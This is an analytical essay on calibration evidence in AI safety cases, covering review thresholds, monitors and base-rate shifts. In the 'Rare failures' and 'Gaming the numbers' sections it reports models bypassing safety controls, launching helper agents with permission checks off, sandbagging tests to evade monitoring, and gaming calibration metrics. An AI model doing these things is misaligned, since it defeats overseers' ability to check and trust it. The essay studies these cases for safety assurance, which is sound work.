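In a safety case, developers have to explain why their test results mean that the system is safe enough, not just show that they ran the best available tests. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing. A calibration measurement can only be evidence for a claim in that argument, so whether a safety case needs one depends on the claims it makes.

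### Confidence in the argument

Safety engineers also use "confidence" to mean how strongly the argument and evidence in a safety case support its main claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) assess this with Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. They apply it to part of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyber misuse.

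They explain this kind of confidence with the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If the forecaster's past predictions of sun were wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can be 95% confident in this one. A language model can build such a record over thousands of graded answers, but safety cases usually can't because the disasters they concern are rare and each case covers a different system.

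The fragment that Barrett and colleagues examined had seven components, all of which had to hold. Reaching 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard, especially for judgments about the future.

If a model supplies the probabilities, its calibration can still affect confidence in the argument. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models as a panel of experts to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and argue that this is more reproducible than asking people. But an overconfident panel could give the same wrong number every time. If it gave each of the seven components 99.3%, confidence in the whole fragment would be about 95%. If such claims were true only 95% of the time, that confidence should be about 70%.

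### Claims that depend on calibration

A developer may claim that uncertain cases go to a person. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, for example, an AI monitor flags suspected misuse to staff. If the monitor flags every case that scores above a threshold, the developer needs evidence of what that threshold means in practice, and must check this again after any change to the monitor.

A model's decision to hand over to a person doesn't always depend on its confidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a policy that requires the model to get the user's approval before certain actions, such as purchases. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, giving models this policy reduced the rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The type of action triggers the request, so the policy could work even for a model that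 is always certain, and the developer only has to show that the model follows it.

Calibration may also matter when a model serves as a judge or filter. In OpenAI's coding tool, a second model reviews certain commands and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. If the reviewer gives only a verdict, the relevant evidence is its error rate. If the developer gets the verdict by comparing a score with a threshold, the meaning of the score matters too.

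Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that errors can also spread when several models work in sequence, with one planning, another searching and a third acting. Suppose a task has five steps, each done correctly 90% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the task succeeds 59% of the time. If the models report 99% confidence at each step, the system's estimated chance of success will be 95%, and it may not stop to ask for help.

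A judge's scores can also change for reasons unrelated to what it is judging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of unacceptable behavior 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had produced them. A difference this small would matter mainly for cases close to a threshold.

A developer might also claim that users get a warning when an answer is likely to be wrong. Users see only the text, so evidence that token probabilities are calibrated can't support this claim. The developer has to test the numbers or expressions of doubt that users read.

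An argument that a model lacks dangerous abilities usually doesn't require evidence of good calibration, and poor calibration can support it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's qualitative judgment, from a test of biological capabilities, that Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". A model that overestimates how new its ideas are is presumably less useful to someone planning harm, so training that corrected the overestimate could weaken the argument that the model is safe.

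### An example with 1,000 tasks

Suppose two models each complete 1,000 tasks and get 900 right. Model A gives 800 answers a confidence of 0.98 and gets 784 of them right. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 0.58 and gets 116 right. Model B gives every answer a confidence of 0.99. The developer can have people review only 200 answers, and the reviewers catch every error they see.

For model A, the developer finds 84 of the 100 errors by reviewing the 200 low-confidence answers. Model B's answers can't be told apart by confidence, so the developer can only review 200 at random, which finds about 20 errors. After corrections, 98.4% of model A's answers are right, compared with about 92% of model B's.

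Now suppose the developer uses a fixed rule that a person reviews any answer with confidence below 0.90. This threshold makes sense if an error costs ten times as much as a review, because a review is worthwhile when

(1 − confidence) × cost of an error > cost of a review

The developer then retrains model A. The model gets the same answers right and ranks its answers in the same order, but its two confidence levels rise to 0.999 and 0.95. No answer is now below 0.90, so nothing goes to review and all 100 errors get through.

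| | Model A | Model A, retrained | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| Brier score | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.098 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Errors found, reviewing answers below 0.90 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors found, reviewing the 200 least confident | 84 | 84 | about 20 |

The retrained model A and model B have the same accuracy and almost the same ECE, but they need different remedies. Raising the threshold to 0.96 would fix the review process for model A. No threshold can help with model B, because its confidence doesn't distinguish its errors from its correct answers.

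A rule that sends the 200 least confident answers to review still works after retraining, because it uses only the ranking of answers by confidence. The rule depends on discrimination, so AUROC matters more than ECE in a safety case that relies on it. However, the rule has to rank a whole batch, so it can't be used in a system that must decide about each answer immediately. It also sends the same number of answers to review whether a batch is easy or hard.

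### The case for tracking calibration separately

Accuracy is 90% in every column of the table, so it can't show which system has a working review process. Accuracy also doesn't predict calibration well in real models. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues held the prompt fixed, post-training raised ECE by 5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 32 points for Gemma 3 4B, although the two models' accuracy gains were similar.

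Training can also invalidate old evidence. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for some improvement after release, including from additional training that uses more than 10% of the original pretraining compute. Once the model exceeds these allowances, the developer has to write a new safety case. This trigger is sensible for an argument about capabilities, but calibration can change with far less training. In an experiment by He and colleagues, training a small set of added weights on one simple task made a model overconfident, and a trigger based on compute would miss a change like that.

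Buhl and colleagues list as a benefit of safety cases that an explicit argument makes it easier to see what follows when a safeguard stops working. This helps with a confidence threshold only if the argument states which measurement the threshold depends on. Otherwise, the team that retrains the model may not know that the retraining has affected the review process.

### What developers publish

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine public model reports, which covered GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. They describe this as an illustration, not a complete survey, and say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did include calibration results.

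In newer reports, Anthropic and OpenAI measure factual errors in other ways. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics answered from memory, and counted right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. It didn't report how confident the model was in its answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam without a calibration error, though the exam's public leaderboard includes one.

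OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, and measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. These rates matter to users, but they don't show whether the model's confidence would have helped users notice an error.

The nine reports included Google's model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, dated May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now lists several newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, so the survey doesn't cover Google's latest releases.

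When a developer publishes no calibration figure for a model, an outside company building a review process around that model has to measure calibration itself. The developer may still have measured it, and the omission isn't necessarily a gap in the safety case, because a public report has to make few of the claims that depend on calibration.

### Repair after training

One objection is that developers can correct calibration after training, so they needn't treat it as a training outcome. In the example, mapping the retrained model A's 0.999 back to 0.98 and its 0.95 back to 0.58 would make the old threshold work again.

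The objection is a good one. A safety case is about the system in use, so the record should cover the calibration of the final confidence signal, after any correction. A developer that corrects its model well does not need to show that the uncorrected model was calibrated.

But developers have to measure calibration to fit the correction, and measure it again after later training to check that the correction still holds. A correction also wouldn't help with model B, because mapping its 0.99 to 0.90 would reduce its ECE to zero without making any error easier to find. Developers therefore need to know how training affected AUROC even if they plan to apply a correction afterwards.

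### From tests to deployment

Calibration on a benchmark may not carry over to real use. A model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 on its training task but 0.21 on other tests. OpenAI similarly warns that its alignment test results from simulated coding work inside the company may not represent outside use.

Monitors can also be miscalibrated in deployment because misuse is much rarer there than in most test sets. Suppose a monitor is calibrated on a test set in which half the cases are misuse. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a case is misuse. If only one case in 1,000 is misuse in deployment, and the evidence in each case is as informative as before, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9% rather than 90%.

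The monitor would still catch the same share of misuse at the same threshold. For a safety case, that share and the rate of false alarms may be more useful than ECE, since neither changes just because misuse becomes rarer. They can still change if the misuse looks different, for example because people learn to avoid detection.

A developer can best answer the wider objection by measuring calibration on real tasks. Human review provides correct labels only for the answers the system sends to review, so reviewing model A's 200 uncertain answers would not find the 16 errors among the other 800. The developer also has to check a random sample of the answers that skip review. This takes more work and finds few errors, about two for every 100 answers checked in model A's case.

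### Rare failures

Average scores can also hide the failures that matter most. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls or started helper agents with permission checks turned off in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Even if the model had been fully confident in every case, these completions would have added at most 0.0001 to its ECE.

Checking calibration at very high confidence takes a lot of data. If a test finds no errors in n independent answers, the highest error rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is about 3/n. To show that answers a model gives with 99.99% confidence are wrong no more than one time in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 such answers without a mistake. The objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a one in ten million chance of disaster per year, is far too strict for a calibration test to support directly.

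Many rare failures aren't factual mistakes either. A model may bypass a permission check without being wrong about what it is doing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense accept that standard calibration metrics won't detect actions that models take with very low probability. Anthropic tests separately whether its model can intentionally take actions very rarely. A calibration record can't replace such tests, and it could do some harm if reviewers took a low ECE as reassurance about failures that ECE doesn't measure. Critics of safety cases in other industries already warn that such cases can give a false sense of security.

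### Gaming the numbers

A model can get a low ECE by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence, or by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence, as in Damani and colleagues' toy task. Both tricks are easy to detect if the developer also reports accuracy and AUROC.

These metrics can't detect a model that reports its confidence honestly in tests and dishonestly in use. There is no evidence that current models do this, but related behavior makes the possibility hard to dismiss. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without being caught when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert things it believed to be false when a system prompt told it to.

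How much this matters depends on the type of safety case. Barrett and colleagues distinguish arguments that a model can be trusted from control arguments, which hold that safeguards would prevent harm by a model able to cause it. A control argument that allows for a model trying to deceive people can't rely on that model's own statements about which of its outputs need checking. The developer can use a separate monitor instead, but then has to test that monitor's scores.

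### Changing how benchmarks are scored

Kalai and colleagues would rather change the main score so that it penalizes confident errors more than abstentions. This may influence developers more than another column in a table would, because they compete on the main score and could ignore the column. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider the two ideas compatible.

The net score on AA-Omniscience is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero. This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule for a confidence target of 50%. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Accuracy alone would therefore have shown an improvement, but Mythos 5.1's net score of 0.57 was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, a difference within the margin of error.

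But a single net score leaves out a lot that a safety case might need. A model could score 0.57 by getting 57% of the questions right and declining the rest, or by getting 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. Anthropic also publishes the breakdown, which shows this difference. Even so, the test provides little information about the model's behavior at a threshold of 90% or 99%, where a review process might operate. Scoring the model at many thresholds would fill this gap, but the developer would then be measuring most of what a calibration record would contain.

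Rescoring therefore seems better suited to changing what developers train for, and a separate record to supporting a specific claim about a deployed system.

### What a useful record would contain

A safety case would need more than one ECE per model. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tested 15 small open models on five benchmarks with five versions of the prompt and measured calibration separately for each combination. Conclusions about reliability could change with the evaluation method, so the record has to describe the method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

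A record for model A might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim it supports | Fewer than 4% of the answers that skip review are wrong |
| Confidence signal | The model's stated probability, with the full prompt and any later correction |
| Tasks | 1,000 tasks drawn at random from recent use, graded by people |
| Version | Exact model weights, system prompt, tools and reasoning setting |
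| Overall results | Accuracy 90% (95% interval 88% to 92%), mean confidence 90%, ECE 0, Brier score 0.064, AUROC 0.86 |
| Results at the threshold | 20% of answers go to review; 2.0% of the rest are wrong (interval 1.2% to 3.2%) |
| Measure again when | Any item under "version" changes, the tasks change, or a regular check finds too many errors |

A real record would also give intervals for ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. The results at the threshold matter most here because they test the claim directly. Although the measured rate was 2%, its interval makes "fewer than 4%" a reasonable claim but not "fewer than 3%". If some errors are much more harmful than others, the developer should report those separately, since the 16 errors that skip review could include the worst ones.

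The exact model version matters because one name can refer to several versions. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. Its card has a dated change log, which records that OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's health scores after finding a mistake in the test setup. A calibration record could include the same kind of log, so that anyone relying on an old threshold can see when the evidence for it changed.

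The regular check can be small. Suppose the developer grades 100 random answers that skipped review each week and repeats the full measurement if five or more are wrong. While the true error rate is 2%, this gives a false alarm about one week in 20. If retraining raises the error rate to 10%, as in the example, each weekly check has only about a 2% chance of missing the change. The developer should also watch the share of answers going to review. In the example it falls from 20% to zero, a clear warning before anyone grades an answer. A smaller change in calibration might be harder to detect with either check.

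Calibration is harder to measure on some kinds of work, because the metrics need a confidence and a judgment of right or wrong for each answer. Most question-answering and mathematics tests already provide the judgment, but a report or a large piece of software can be partly right, and a single confidence for the whole thing may not mean much. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard calibration on open-ended writing as an unsolved problem, and argue that developers should report calibration on simpler tasks in the meantime. Those results help a safety case only if the simpler tasks resemble the ones the system will perform.

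### Existing requirements

Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues wrote that frontier AI had no such standard, and that they knew of no standard guidelines on how developers should assess confidence in a safety case. A narrower rule on model calibration could still exist within a requirement about testing or accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense rely on professional norms, and want leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers of research papers to treat a missing calibration score as a flaw in the method.

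Anthropic's compliance framework covers California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The company's published results on factual errors don't include calibration figures, which suggests that neither regime clearly requires them. This is weak evidence, because a company could give such figures to a regulator privately. It also doesn't show whether some other law, standard or company policy requires them.

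A regulator that relied on safety cases might not need a specific rule on calibration. Under Buhl and colleagues' approach, developers choose their own methods but have to state their assumptions and explain why their evidence is enough. A developer that claims its system sends uncertain answers to a person would already have to show that the system can identify them, while one that makes no such claim could leave calibration out.
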